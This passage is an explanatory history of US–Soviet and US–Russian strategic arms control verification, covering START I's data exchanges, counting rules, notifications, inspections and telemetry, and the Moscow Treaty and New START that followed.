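START I's data base was a memorandum of understanding that listed the number and type of weapons at each declared site. Its first figures were for forces as of 1 September 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which reproduces the American government's commentary. Annexes gave technical data for each type of missile, bomber and cruise missile, and set standards for the photographs and site diagrams each side had to supply.

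The memorandum gave coordinates to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, whereas the INF memorandum had given them to the second. A minute of latitude is nearly two kilometres, so two similar buildings could have the same listed coordinates. If that happened, the side receiving the data could ask for more detail, and the other side had 15 days to answer.

Both governments had to update every figure within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, and again every six months. The first six-month period ran from 1 January to 30 June 1995, so the first regular update was due by the end of July. A government could omit some of the technical annexes if they had not changed, but it had to restate all weapon numbers.

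Each side could publish the 1990 figures and photographs, so anyone could now read official Soviet figures that Soviet diplomats at the SALT talks had not known. Coordinates and site diagrams stayed secret, and the two governments had to consult before releasing later data.

### What counted

Several counting rules made the declarations easier to check. Under the text in the State Department's *START Treaty*, every deployed launcher counted as holding a missile, even if a crew had taken the missile out for repair. Emptying a silo for a day therefore didn't lower a country's count, and counting silos by satellite also gave the number of missiles in them for the treaty's purposes. A launch canister counted as a full missile from the day it left the plant where workers loaded it until someone fired the missile or removed it for destruction. A new silo began to count once builders had poured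 the concrete or 12 months after they started digging, whichever came first.

The attribution rule worked similarly for warheads. The memorandum fixed the number for missile types that existed in 1991. A new type counted as carrying the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had flight-tested it with, including simulated releases. If a missile released three re-entry vehicles in a test and simulated releasing five more, the type counted as carrying eight.

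A country could still cheat by testing a large missile with few re-entry vehicles and adding more in a crisis. START I limited this by setting a minimum for the attributed number of warheads, based on throw-weight, which is roughly the weight of everything the missile's main stages lift, including the re-entry vehicles and the device that releases them. For most new types, the attributed number had to be at least 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type, rounded down. A hypothetical missile with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, tested with only one 150-kilogram re-entry vehicle, would count as carrying at least two warheads, because 40 per cent of 1,000 is 400, and 400 divided by 150 is about 2.7.

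The counting rules were much more generous for bombers. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty let it carry 20 missiles. Together, those 150 bombers could carry 3,000 missiles but counted as 1,500 warheads. The first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind could carry 2,880 missiles and counted as 1,440 warheads. A bomber equipped only for other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead, so each side could have loaded well over 6,000 weapons without exceeding the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads.

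A government could also lower the number of warheads attributed to existing missile types, by up to 1,250 in total. But all missiles of one type at an ICBM base had to have the same attributed number, so an inspector there needed to remember only one number for each type.

### More than eighty kinds of message

Notifications kept the data current between the six-monthly updates. The State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* describes more than 80 kinds of notification in ten groups. Most went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the two communications centres that already handled INF messages. The receiving centre had an hour to acknowledge each message, and all times were in Greenwich Mean Time.

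| Group | An example | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A change in the number of missiles at a base | Within 5 days |
| Movement | The arrival of a missile that was not deployed | Within 48 hours |
| Throw-weight | A test in which a missile lifts more than its declared throw-weight | Within 5 days |
| Conversion and elimination | A plan to destroy a missile | At least 30 days ahead |
| Displays for satellites | A list of bombers that cannot move into the open | Within 12 hours of the request |
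| Flight tests and telemetry | A complaint that a tape is incomplete | Within 60 days of receiving it |
| New types | The first prototype missile leaving a factory | At least 48 hours ahead |
| Changes to earlier messages | A new date for moving a mobile launcher | At least 12 hours before the original date |
| Inspections | A team coming for a short-notice inspection | At least 16 hours before it lands |
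| Operational dispersals | Forces spreading out in a crisis | Within 18 hours |

The notifications were meant to help each side understand what its satellites detected and prepare for inspections, according to another part of the government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*. Bush and Gorbachev had also agreed in June 1990 that each side would send a yearly forecast of its forces. The forecast was due by 1 February and was not binding, but a government that later expected to have more weapons of any type than it had forecast had to give 30 days' notice.

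### One missile's messages

Suppose a new SS-25 leaves the plant at Votkinsk on 3 March 1997. American monitors at the gate read its serial number, and it then starts to count towards the limit on non-deployed mobile missiles. The missile reaches a base by train on 9 March. By 11 March, Russia must report its serial number, the dates and places of departure and arrival, and that it travelled by rail.

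A few weeks later, a crew loads the missile onto a new launcher. This raises the base's total of deployed missiles, so Russia reports the change within five days. The launcher now belongs to a "restricted area" of at most five square kilometres, which may hold no more than ten launchers. The July update includes the missile in that area's total.

For much of a road-mobile missile's life, its owner did not have to send any notifications specifically about it. Its crew could drive it around a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometres, nearly the size of England, without telling the Americans. The rules for missiles on trains were stricter, and the owner had to give 24 hours' notice before one left its garrison, even for a routine trip.

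In 2001 Russia moves the missile and its launcher to another base. It must announce the move at least 24 hours ahead, finish it within 25 days and confirm the arrival within 48 hours. The confirmation repeats the serial number and lists the launcher's positions, at least one for every four days it was outside the deployment area. American analysts can compare those positions with any photographs they have.

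In 2008 the missile is too old to keep. At least 30 days before destroying it, Russia sends notice of the serial number, place, date and method, and American inspectors can come to watch. Russia then sends a final message to remove the missile from the data. The legal commentary *START I* explains that such a weapon leaves the count only after its owner has followed the agreed procedures, so leaving it neglected in a shed would not be enough. If Russia fired the missile in a test instead, it would still have to destroy the empty canister.

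The notifications had gaps. Russia reported the first train journey only after it had ended, too late to point a satellite at the train. Only mobile ICBMs had unique identifiers. For missiles in silos and submarines, the notifications recorded how many there were and where, so one missile could replace another of the same type without anyone outside noticing. That mattered less for missiles whose launchers were easy to count.

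### Twelve kinds of inspection

Besides factory monitoring, START I provided for nine kinds of inspection and three kinds of exhibition, in which the host displayed weapons for the other side to examine. The table combines the quotas in the government commentary with the deadlines in the State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. In the last column, the first figure is the minimum notice before the team landed. For short-notice inspections, the second figure is when the team named the site.

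| Type | Purpose | How many | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline data | Check the first declared figures | Declared sites, during a four-month period | 16 hours; site named 4–48 hours after landing |
| Data update | Check later figures | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections; two at any one site | 16 hours; 4–24 hours after landing |
| New facility | Check the figures for a new site | Within 60 days of its declaration | 16 hours; 4–48 hours after landing |
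| Suspect-site | Check that nobody is secretly assembling mobile ICBMs | Part of the same 15 | 16 hours; 4–24 hours after landing |
| Re-entry vehicle | Check that a missile carries no more than its attributed number | 10 a year; two at any one base | 16 hours; 4–24 hours after landing |
| Post-exercise dispersal | Account for mobile missiles after an exercise | Up to 40% of the bases involved | 16 hours; no more than 4 hours after landing |
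| Conversion or elimination | Check that the owner followed the agreed procedures | No yearly quota | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Close-out | Confirm that a site has closed | Within 60 days of the announcement | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Formerly declared facility | Check that a closed site stays closed | 3 a year; two at any one site | 16 hours; 4–24 hours after landing |
| Technical characteristics exhibition | Confirm missile dimensions and other data | Each type and variant | 72 hours, naming the site |
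| Distinguishability exhibition | Show how to tell bombers and cruise missiles apart | One of each type, category and variant | 72 hours, naming the site |
| Baseline exhibition | Confirm that converted and training bombers meet the rules | Each such aircraft | 72 hours, naming the site |

Together, the three yearly quotas allowed each side 28 short-notice inspections, compared with 20 in the busiest years of the INF Treaty. After finishing at one site, a team could go straight to another served by the same airport, which saved a flight home and made inspections harder for the host to predict.

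Each side could list up to 400 inspectors, twice as many as under the INF Treaty. The host could reject a proposed inspector only if the person was under indictment in its territory, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled before. It could reject a proposed factory monitor for any reason, because monitors stayed longer and moved around more freely.

Inspectors could make suspect-site inspections only at sites on an agreed list, which had three on each side when the treaty was signed. Some American officials had once considered broader "anytime, anywhere" inspections. The listed plants did not officially make mobile ICBMs but could handle missiles at least as large as the smallest of them, so they were the likeliest places for a second, secret assembly line. Inspectors went there to confirm that no such line existed. They would not have found one at an unlisted site, such as a tractor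 factory, though the government would still have had to hide the work from satellites.

Mobile missiles were hardest to count when they were away from their bases, so START I provided for inspections after a dispersal. A government could send its mobile missiles out for an exercise of up to 30 days, no more than twice in any two calendar years. It had to report the start within 18 hours, and the other side could not carry out data update or re-entry vehicle inspections at those bases until the exercise ended. The host then had eight hours to report how many launchers had not returned to each area, where they were and why. After that, the other side had at most 48 hours to choose bases to visit. If five bases had taken part, it could pick two. Inspectors added the missiles at a base to those that had not returned and checked that the total did not exceed the declared number. A government that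 had kept an extra missile among the dispersed ones would have had little time to move it elsewhere.

START I made a much larger exception for a real crisis. In an "operational dispersal", a government could send out its mobile missiles, submarines and bombers for as long as it liked, suspend nearly all its notifications and refuse inspections. When the dispersal ended, it had three days to resume notifications and supply the missing information. Inspections resumed after four days. This meant the checks could stop when the two sides trusted each other least, but each government probably wanted the exception for itself, since accurately reporting where its missiles were would have been dangerous just before a possible war.

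At a technical characteristics exhibition, the host showed one missile of each type and variant, and the visitors compared it with the data in the memorandum. A separate agreement scheduled these exhibitions for the first 240 days after signature, long before the treaty took effect. Later inspection teams could then identify a missile from its length and diameter. An American team's kit, listed in the State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, included five 30-metre measuring tapes and ten 3-metre ones.

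Bombers needed a different kind of exhibition because two aircraft of the same type could count as ten warheads or one, depending on whether they could carry long-range cruise missiles. The host had to point out a visible difference between them. The American B-2 needed no such exhibition because nobody had tested it with a long-range nuclear cruise missile.

START I also expanded the INF rule that let one side ask the other to bring its missiles into view of satellites. Each side could make seven such requests a year, for road-mobile missiles, missiles on trains or the bombers at an air base. The host had to display the weapons within 12 hours of the request and leave them in the open until 18 hours after it. Each request for road-mobile missiles could cover up to a tenth of the host's deployed launchers, all at one base.

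### What a missile's telemetry reveals

Under SALT II, the two sides had disagreed about which readings from encrypted test flights the other side needed. START I avoided that question by requiring the testing country to broadcast all measurements made on board the missile. The testing country could not encrypt the signal, jam it, send it in a narrow beam that foreign stations would miss, or store the readings in a recoverable capsule. After the flight, it also had to give the other side tapes of all the data.

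The tapes were useful mainly because analysts could estimate weight from acceleration, which equals thrust divided by mass. Suppose that, near the end of its flight, the small powered stage that releases the re-entry vehicles weighs 2,000 kilograms fully loaded and has an engine with 4,000 newtons of thrust. It accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. If it drops a 200-kilogram re-entry vehicle, the next burn pushes only 1,800 kilograms and the acceleration rises to about 2.2. An analyst can see the release in the data and estimate the re-entry vehicle's weight.

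START I required an acceleration profile precise enough to show such changes. The State Department's *Protocol on Telemetric Information* required the tester to give the missile's acceleration in three dimensions at least five times a second, with a precision better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. If its measurements weren't good enough, it had to give the best profile it could. The profile also shows when each stage burns out and separates, and how heavy a load the missile is lifting. The other side could use this to check the missile's declared throw-weight. The treaty also limited the combined throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles to 3,600 tonnes.

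A simulated release is harder to spot because the stage loses no weight. But the stage must still turn and adjust its speed as if it were aiming a re-entry vehicle at a separate target, and the profile helps analysts find those manoeuvres. Each simulated release counted towards the number of warheads attributed to the missile type.

To interpret a telemetry tape, the recipient needs to know how the data are arranged and what they measure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information* explains that the transmitter arranges bits into words and words into frames, with a special pattern marking the start of each frame. The tester had to describe this arrangement and any compression or error correction. It had to name the measurements and explain how to convert them into physical units only for data that analysts needed to determine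 acceleration, stage separation and the release of re-entry vehicles. The recipient got all other data without labels. The tester also did not have to explain signals from the re-entry vehicle itself, but it could not use that channel for data about the rest of the missile.

As exceptions to the ban on concealment, each side could encrypt data or record it in a capsule in up to 11 test flights a year. A flight that used both methods counted twice. Encryption was allowed only for retired missile types and for two flights a year of one type still in service, and only for data from the front section after that section had separated from the rest of the missile. A side could never encrypt data about the missile's main stages or the stage that released the re-entry vehicles. Data about these stages mattered for checking the treaty's limits, so the exceptions did little to weaken verification.

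Testers needed capsules to record data during re-entry. Friction with the atmosphere surrounds a re-entry vehicle with charged particles that block radio signals, so testers can keep readings from this period only by storing them on board. A party that recovered a recording had to hand it over. Where possible, it also had to broadcast from the same re-entry vehicle before and after the blackout, so the other side could check that the recording was genuine. The Minuteman II was allowed to store re-entry data throughout its flight because it was designed that way and changing it would have been expensive.

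The United States also intercepted Soviet telemetry by satellite, so it did not depend entirely on the tapes. While START was still under negotiation, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, judged the Soviet data it could intercept "adequate but not robust" in a memorandum titled *Telemetry Signal Parameters*. It wanted the Soviet Union to keep broadcasting at the same strength and recommended exchanging tapes as well. Having both sources was better than having either alone, because a doctored tape might not match the intercepted signals.

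### Five parties, and fifteen years in force

The Soviet Union broke up less than five months after signing START I, leaving strategic weapons in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The Lisbon Protocol of May 1992 made all four parties to the treaty alongside the United States, and the State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* names the five governments. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine each opened one airport to inspection teams, while Russia and the United States had to keep two or three open. An American plane that entered from the west could fly between the airports in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and western Russia, so some teams could go from one country to the next without first returning home.

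The exchange of data and telemetry began before the treaty took effect in December 1994, and the baseline inspections followed in 1995. At a Pentagon briefing in the treaty's early days, Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the On-Site Inspection Agency, whose staff carried out the inspections, called the information exchange "the heart of START".

Some of the next complaints were about the inspectors' comfort and safety. Russia had been flying American teams to its bases in AN-12 transport planes not equipped for passengers. In December 1995, according to the State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the United States thanked Russia for responding promptly and said it had received assurances that the flights would stop.

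Other problems involved measurements and data. A Department of Defense list of later agreements includes extra procedures for confirming the size of submarine missiles' first stages and corrections to the technical data on shelters for rail-mobile missiles. Several more problems involved telemetry. The original treaty gave the tester 50 days to hand over its tapes, the recipient 45 days to complain about them and the tester another 30 to reply. The parties later added 15 days to each deadline, presumably because the work took longer than negotiators had expected. In November 1997 they were still clarifying how to describe measurements too long to fit into a single telemetry word, as the Department of Defense's *Annex to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XVI* (1997) records.

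None of these disputes was about a hidden missile, and the treaty's joint commission could settle them by changing the detailed rules without another Senate vote. By May 2002 the parties had reached at least 48 numbered agreements of this kind, most of which made the checks easier to carry out.

Russia and the United States recorded their tests in different ways, so under the State Department's *Annex 1 to the Telemetry Protocol* they supplied each other with machines to play the tapes. Later rules covered training and spare parts. The National Security Agency, which handles American signals intelligence, used Russian equipment to process Russian tapes until the treaty expired in December 2009. Three of the machines went to the National Cryptologic Museum in early 2017, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cold War Telemetry Processing Unit*.

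## 2002–2011: the Moscow Treaty without verification, then New START

By November 2001, inspectors had been checking START I for more than six years. President George W. Bush thought negotiating such treaties had become needlessly slow. When President Vladimir Putin visited Washington that month, Bush told him that the United States would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whether or not Russia signed anything. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*, a history of the talks that followed, Bush offered to "write it down on a piece of paper" but thought a handshake would be enough. Putin wanted a "reliable and verifiable agreement", with counting rules and inspections like those of START I.

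The two presidents signed the Moscow Treaty in Moscow on 24 May 2002. It was a compromise that gave Russia a treaty but let the United States decide most of its contents. The treaty was about 500 words long and provided for no inspections. Mayhew and colleagues point out that START I's inspection protocol alone ran to 74 pages.

### One number, on one day

Article I set the only limit, requiring each side to reduce its "strategic nuclear warheads" to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 31 December 2012 while letting it choose its own mix of missiles, submarines and bombers. Article II confirmed that START I remained in force. Article III set up a commission that was supposed to meet twice a year, and Article IV let either side leave on three months' notice without giving a reason. START I had required six months' notice and a claim that extraordinary events had put the country's supreme interests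 at risk.

The Moscow Treaty never defined "strategic nuclear warheads", so each government used its own definition. The Americans counted warheads on missiles in their launchers and bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, apart from a few spares. The Russians left out bomber weapons because none were on board the aircraft. Russian negotiators had asked for START I's counting rules, but under those rules the force that the Pentagon planned to keep would have counted as nearly 4,000 warheads. Much of the excess would have come from submarines in overhaul, bombers assigned to conventional missions and four Trident submarines that the Navy was converting to carry conventional cruise missiles.

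The Arms Control Association's *The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) At a Glance* notes that the limit also took effect and expired on the same day, 31 December 2012. Until then each side could keep as many warheads as START I allowed. The United States had asked during the talks for the right to exceed the limit temporarily, but it didn't need that right because the treaty set no interim limits. Each government would have had to report its total only once, at the end, but New START replaced the Moscow Treaty almost two years earlier.

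### Why the treaty had no inspections

The Moscow Treaty set a binding limit but included no procedures for verifying it, although neither government had dismissed verification. In March 2002 Bush had called it "the most important thing" in the planned agreement, and some Pentagon officials had wanted verification procedures to be the only legally binding part.

The American delegation suggested more detailed data, extra site visits and perhaps inspections to count the warheads on individual missiles. Russia agreed that the treaty needed such measures but wanted a formal system, with fixed numbers of inspections at named sites. The Americans preferred a looser promise to cooperate. The two sides had not settled the matter by the May summit and agreed to keep talking afterwards. The Congressional Research Service found that those discussions did not take place until 2006, when the two countries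 began to consider a replacement for START I.

Bush argued that the treaty could do without detailed rules because Russia was now a friend. He told the Senate that Cold War treaties had regulated each side's every step because the two sides distrusted each other, and that this was no longer necessary. His officials also wanted to be able to put warheads back on missiles if the world became more dangerous. Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official, told senators that it would be imprudent to "set in stone" the level and type of American nuclear forces. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said that Washington would have enough information anyway. START I inspections would continue until 2009, and American officials also learned much through the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped Russia secure and dismantle its old weapons.

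START I was less useful for this purpose than Powell implied. Its inspectors confirmed that a missile carried no more than the number of warheads attributed to its type. A missile attributed with eight warheads passed if it carried only four, and the inspectors might not have been able to determine the actual number. In July 2009 the American force counted as 5,916 warheads under START I, while a State Department report from the middle of that year gave 2,126 under the Moscow Treaty. Both figures were correct under their own treaty's counting rules. Russia could check the first by counting launchers, but it depended largely on the American government's word for the second.

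START I was due to expire three years before the Moscow Treaty's deadline. The Senate approved the Moscow Treaty by 95 votes to 0 in March 2003, but it required the president to report every year on what START inspections had revealed about Russia's reductions, and on whether the government was considering extending the inspections past 2009. The main complaint in Russia was about stored warheads, because the United States could keep both its launchers and the warheads removed from them, while Russia would have to scrap many of its ageing missiles for lack of money. General Yuri Baluyevsky of the Russian General Staff said after the signing that the treaty's commission could still discuss the stored warheads, but it never did. The commission rarely met, because the treaty contained so few rules that there was little to disagree about.

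### Sixteen months without inspectors

In 2008, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT)*, the two governments agreed to develop a legally binding arrangement to follow START I, but they still disagreed about what it should contain. The Bush administration wanted to keep some of START I's monitoring to help verify the Moscow Treaty, while Russia wanted a full replacement with detailed definitions and limits. Barack Obama accepted the Russian approach when he took office in 2009, but START I was due to expire in less than a year. The parties could have extended it, but they let it expire on 5 December 2009 while they were still negotiating its successor.

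For fourteen months after START I expired in December 2009, no treaty gave either side the right to inspect the other's strategic forces. The Moscow Treaty was still in force, but neither side could use inspections to check that the other was moving towards its limit. The two governments had promised to keep working in the spirit of START I, but that promise didn't require Russia to admit inspectors, announce missile movements or hand over test data. New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and allowed inspections only from the sixtieth day, so the gap between inspections was about sixteen months.

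During the sixteen months between the end of START I and the first New START inspections, both countries still had satellites and could compare new photographs with fifteen years of START I records. A secret build-up large enough to matter would have been difficult in that time at the rate Russia was building missiles, and there is no public evidence that Russia tried one. However, the Americans could not closely inspect the RS-24, a new missile whose deployment Russia had timed for the end of START I. The RS-24 carried several warheads, and START II, a 1993 treaty that never took effect, would have banned land-based missiles of this kind. Russia displayed the RS-24 to American inspectors when New START inspections began in April 2011.

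Russia's first New START figures surprised many analysts. Russia had 1,537 warheads on 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already below limits that it did not have to meet until 2018. The United States had 1,800 warheads on 882. Some critics said that Washington had made concessions for nothing. Others pointed out that Russia was retiring old missiles faster than it was building new ones, and that its totals could rise again without a limit. The totals did rise for several years before the limits took effect.

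### What the two sides declared

In July 2009 Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev told their negotiators to make verification simpler and cheaper than under START I and to set two limits, one on missiles and bombers and one on warheads. The negotiators settled on 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads, and added a third limit of 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large stock of empty launchers that it could fill in a crisis.

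The two governments made their first data exchange on 22 March 2011, 45 days after the treaty took effect, and updated it every six months. Each told the other where its missiles, launchers and bombers were and how many warheads were on the deployed missiles at each base. The public saw much less. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) gives only totals for Russia, with no breakdown by missile type.

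Outsiders can infer a good deal from totals alone. Between March and September 2020, the American count rose by 20 deployed missiles and bombers and 84 warheads. Each American missile submarine had 20 usable tubes, so one submarine had probably returned from maintenance. Dividing 84 by 20 suggests that its missiles carried about four warheads each. Outsiders can also misread totals. When Russia's declared warheads climbed to 1,796 in September 2016, some American commentators wondered whether Russia would ignore the 1,550 limit. The count had risen because Russia was deploying new missiles before retiring old ones, and by the deadline of 5 February 2018 its declared total was 1,444.

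Between New START data exchanges, the two governments updated the figures through notifications. Each had to report, for example, when one of its heavy bombers left the country for more than 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. They exchanged about 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year.

### Two types of inspection

New START allowed each side 18 short-notice inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten Type One inspections, at sites with both deployed and non-deployed weapons, and eight Type Two inspections, at sites with only non-deployed ones. Type One inspectors went to missile, submarine and bomber bases. They checked the declared numbers and could also choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles. Type Two inspectors went to sites such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges. They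 could also confirm that a closed site was still closed or that the other side had destroyed a missile properly.

As under START I, exhibitions dealt with questions about a whole type of weapon. In the first year, the United States displayed the B-1B bomber to show that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The United States also had three years to show that its four converted Trident submarines could no longer launch ballistic missiles. Russian inspectors could check the tubes again if they later found one of those submarines at a base they were inspecting. They could do this up to six times over the life of the treaty, and no more than twice for any one submarine.

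### How a few serial numbers test the whole database

START I required serial numbers only for mobile missiles. New START required them for every ICBM, submarine-launched missile and heavy bomber it covered, usually using the manufacturer's existing number. The shared database listed each numbered weapon at one location at a time, so moving a missile between sites changed the entries for both.

If inspectors at a Siberian storage depot find a missile numbered 4127, a correct database will show that number on the depot's list and nowhere else. For the database to be correct, Russia must have reported when the missile left its factory, reached a base, came out of its launcher and moved to the depot. A false or missing report would probably leave 4127 on the wrong list. By reading one number, the inspectors therefore check a series of past reports and learn something about the lists for sites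 they haven't visited.

The host had to supply these records before it knew which site the inspectors would choose, so it risked being caught if it made a false entry for any site.

A rough calculation shows that checking a small sample can give inspectors a good chance of finding false data. If one entry in a hundred were wrong, inspectors who read 200 randomly chosen numbers in a year would have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A government that intended to cheat would be more likely to put all the false entries at one site. If inspectors could visit 18 different sites a year, chosen at random from 35, they would have about a 51 per cent chance of reaching that site in the first year and an 88 per cent chance within three years. These figures are a little too high, because inspectors could read the numbers on all spare missiles at a site but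 only on the deployed missiles they had selected. A government that began cheating in the first year would also have had to avoid detection for up to nine years before the treaty's original term ended, and its chance of being caught would have kept growing.

### What changed from START I

The table compares the two treaties, using figures from the Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association.

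| Subject | START I | New START | What replaced the older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warhead counting | A fixed number for each missile type | The re-entry vehicles on each deployed missile | Declared numbers for individual missiles, with sample checks |
| Short-notice inspections | 28 a year, of four kinds | 18 a year: ten Type One, eight Type Two | Two checks in each Type One inspection |
| Factory monitoring | Permanent, at plants making mobile ICBMs | None | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory |
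| Mobile ICBMs | 1,100 warheads; 250 non-deployed missiles; 110 non-deployed launchers | No separate limits | The overall limits, and restrictions on where missiles could be |
| Serial numbers | Mobile ICBMs only | All ICBMs, submarine missiles and nuclear heavy bombers | New START extended the rule |
| Telemetry | Nearly all flight tests | Up to five a year | Nothing; no New START limit required it |
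| Eliminating a silo | Dig it out or blow it up | Either of these, fill it in, or use another method | A demonstration, if the other side had doubts |

The change in warhead counting had the largest effect on verification. Under START I, a count of launchers also gave the official warhead total. Under New START, each side declared its own total, and inspectors could check only a sample of it. Both sides accepted this because they wanted the limit to reflect the weapons they actually deployed. The United States in particular had many missiles carrying fewer warheads than they could. It didn't want to destroy launchers to get rid of warheads that existed only under START I's counting rules.

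The reduction from 28 inspections under START I to 18 under New START was smaller than it looks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* points out that each Type One inspection combined two START I inspections, one to check the data and one to count re-entry vehicles. Ten of these plus eight Type Two inspections therefore equal START I's quota of 28. The equivalence is not exact, because the eight Type Two inspections also had to cover the destruction of weapons, which inspectors under START I could watch without using up any of the 28. Negotiators could accept a smaller number partly because there were fewer places to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group that supported the treaty, counted 35 sites in Russia, compared with 70 in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan under START I.

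Russia, the only side with mobile missiles, had asked for looser rules on them because the old restrictions applied only to its forces. The Americans agreed partly because they had followed these missiles for fifteen years and were fairly confident that they knew how many there were. They also no longer took seriously the fear that Russian crews would reload their launchers with hidden missiles in the middle of a nuclear war, since Russia had never practised doing so. Finally, they accepted that mobile missiles might make both countries safer, because a country whose missiles can survive an attack has less reason to launch them early in a crisis.

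The same reasoning led to the end of factory monitoring. New START did not limit spare missiles, so Russia could build as many as it liked if it declared them and kept them at permitted sites. A hidden spare was worth little without a launcher, and the treaty limited launchers. The 48-hour notice and the serial number let American analysts follow each announced missile from the factory onwards. This cost less than keeping 30 people at the gate, but it was weaker because an unannounced missile might have left unseen.

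Telemetry had mattered under START I because the treaty limited throw-weight and attributed warheads according to flight tests. New START did neither, but it still required each side to provide telemetry recordings on what the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* calls a "parity basis", so that neither gave more than it received. The treaty allowed the sides to exchange data on up to five launches a year, but each provided data on only one. Analysts lost a useful source on how many warheads a new missile could carry. That number no longer determined how many warheads the treaty counted, but it would have helped them estimate how quickly Russia could add warheads if the treaty collapsed.

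New START's cheaper methods of elimination mostly helped the United States. It had 100 empty missile silos that still counted under START I because nobody had excavated them or blown them up. New START allowed the Air Force to fill them with gravel. The Navy could disable four of the 24 tubes on each submarine, whereas START I would have required it to cut out the whole missile section. The other side could ask for a demonstration but could not veto the method. Russia later complained that it could not confirm that some of the American conversions were permanent.

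### The argument in the Senate

The Senate approved New START on 22 December 2010 by 71 votes to 26. The margin was much narrower than for the Moscow Treaty, even though only New START provided for inspections. Verification was only one reason for the difference. Republicans had liked the Moscow Treaty because it barely restricted American forces, and many of the objections to New START concerned missile defence. But senators who worried about Russian cheating could point to losses since START I: no inspectors at Votkinsk, ten fewer inspections a year and far fewer telemetry recordings.

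Edward Warner, who had represented the defense secretary at the negotiations, answered some of these concerns before the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2010. He argued that inspections would deter cheating because each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*. That is a reasonable argument for sampling, but it does not show that 18 inspections deter as well as 28.

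Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that under New START there would be "almost twice as many inspections per facility, per year" as under START I. Using figures from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that is true only if each Type One inspection counts as two. New START would then have 28 inspections for 35 sites, or 0.8 per site, compared with 28 for 70 sites, or 0.4 per site, under START I. If each inspection counts once, New START would have 18 for 35 sites, or about 0.51 per site, an increase of a little under 30 per cent over START I.

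The State Department bureau headed by Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, responded on telemetry with a fact sheet about the new rules, issued on the day of the signing and cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service itself concludes that neither side needed the data to monitor any particular New START limit, though the exchange helped each side understand the other's missiles a little better. The critics could reply that this was true only because the negotiators had dropped the limits that required telemetry. The loss therefore mattered only if the United States still needed those limits.

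Another criticism concerned missiles on trains. New START defined a mobile launcher as one mounted on a "self-propelled device", which describes a missile truck but not a railway wagon pulled by a locomotive. In April 2010, Christopher Ford, a former official, asked whether Russia could put missiles on trains without counting them. Supporters replied that the treaty limited all ICBM launchers and defined a launcher broadly enough to include one on a train. It lacked special rules for trains because Russia had closed its last rail-missile base in 2007. The supporters probably had the better reading, but if Russia had built such a system, it and the United States would still have had to agree on how to inspect it.

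New START banned both countries from converting ICBM silos to hold missile-defence interceptors, or interceptor silos to hold ICBMs. Some senators saw this as a restriction on American defences, but the Obama administration had no plans to convert more silos. The ban also had a practical advantage, because Russian inspectors would otherwise have had grounds to visit interceptor silos to check that they did not contain ICBMs.

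New START depended more heavily on each inspection than START I had, as its critics said, because satellites could no longer confirm the warhead total and there were fewer inspections. Their comparison with START I was less convincing because that treaty had already expired. By December 2010, American inspectors had been absent from Russia for a year, and rejecting New START would have prolonged their absence.

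### More than 300 inspections

Both sides used all 18 inspections in New START's first year. Gottemoeller told reporters in February 2012 that when Russia announced an inspection in the United States, the Americans would often announce one in Russia about a day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The second year's inspections began on February 14, when a Russian team arrived in the United States and an American team arrived in Moscow. This pattern may have made the timing of some inspections easier to guess, but the host still didn't know which site the inspectors would choose.

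The United States seems to have been in more of a hurry than Russia to use its Type One inspections. By October 2012, according to *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*, it had used nine of its ten Type One inspections for that treaty year, but only five of its eight Type Two inspections. Russia had used seven Type One and five Type Two inspections. Both countries completed their quotas before the treaty year ended in February 2013.

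Each side made 18 inspections a year for the first nine years, including 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. Each made two more in early 2020 before the pandemic stopped inspections, bringing the total to 164 per side, or 328 altogether. The two governments had also exchanged 19,852 notifications by April 2020, about six a day, and the State Department's count later passed 25,000. They held at least 15 exhibitions as well. In November 2019 Russia showed American inspectors Avangard, a new hypersonic glide vehicle that is launched into space on an ICBM and then manoeuvres through the atmosphere towards its target.

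## 1995–2020: counting warheads on deployed missiles

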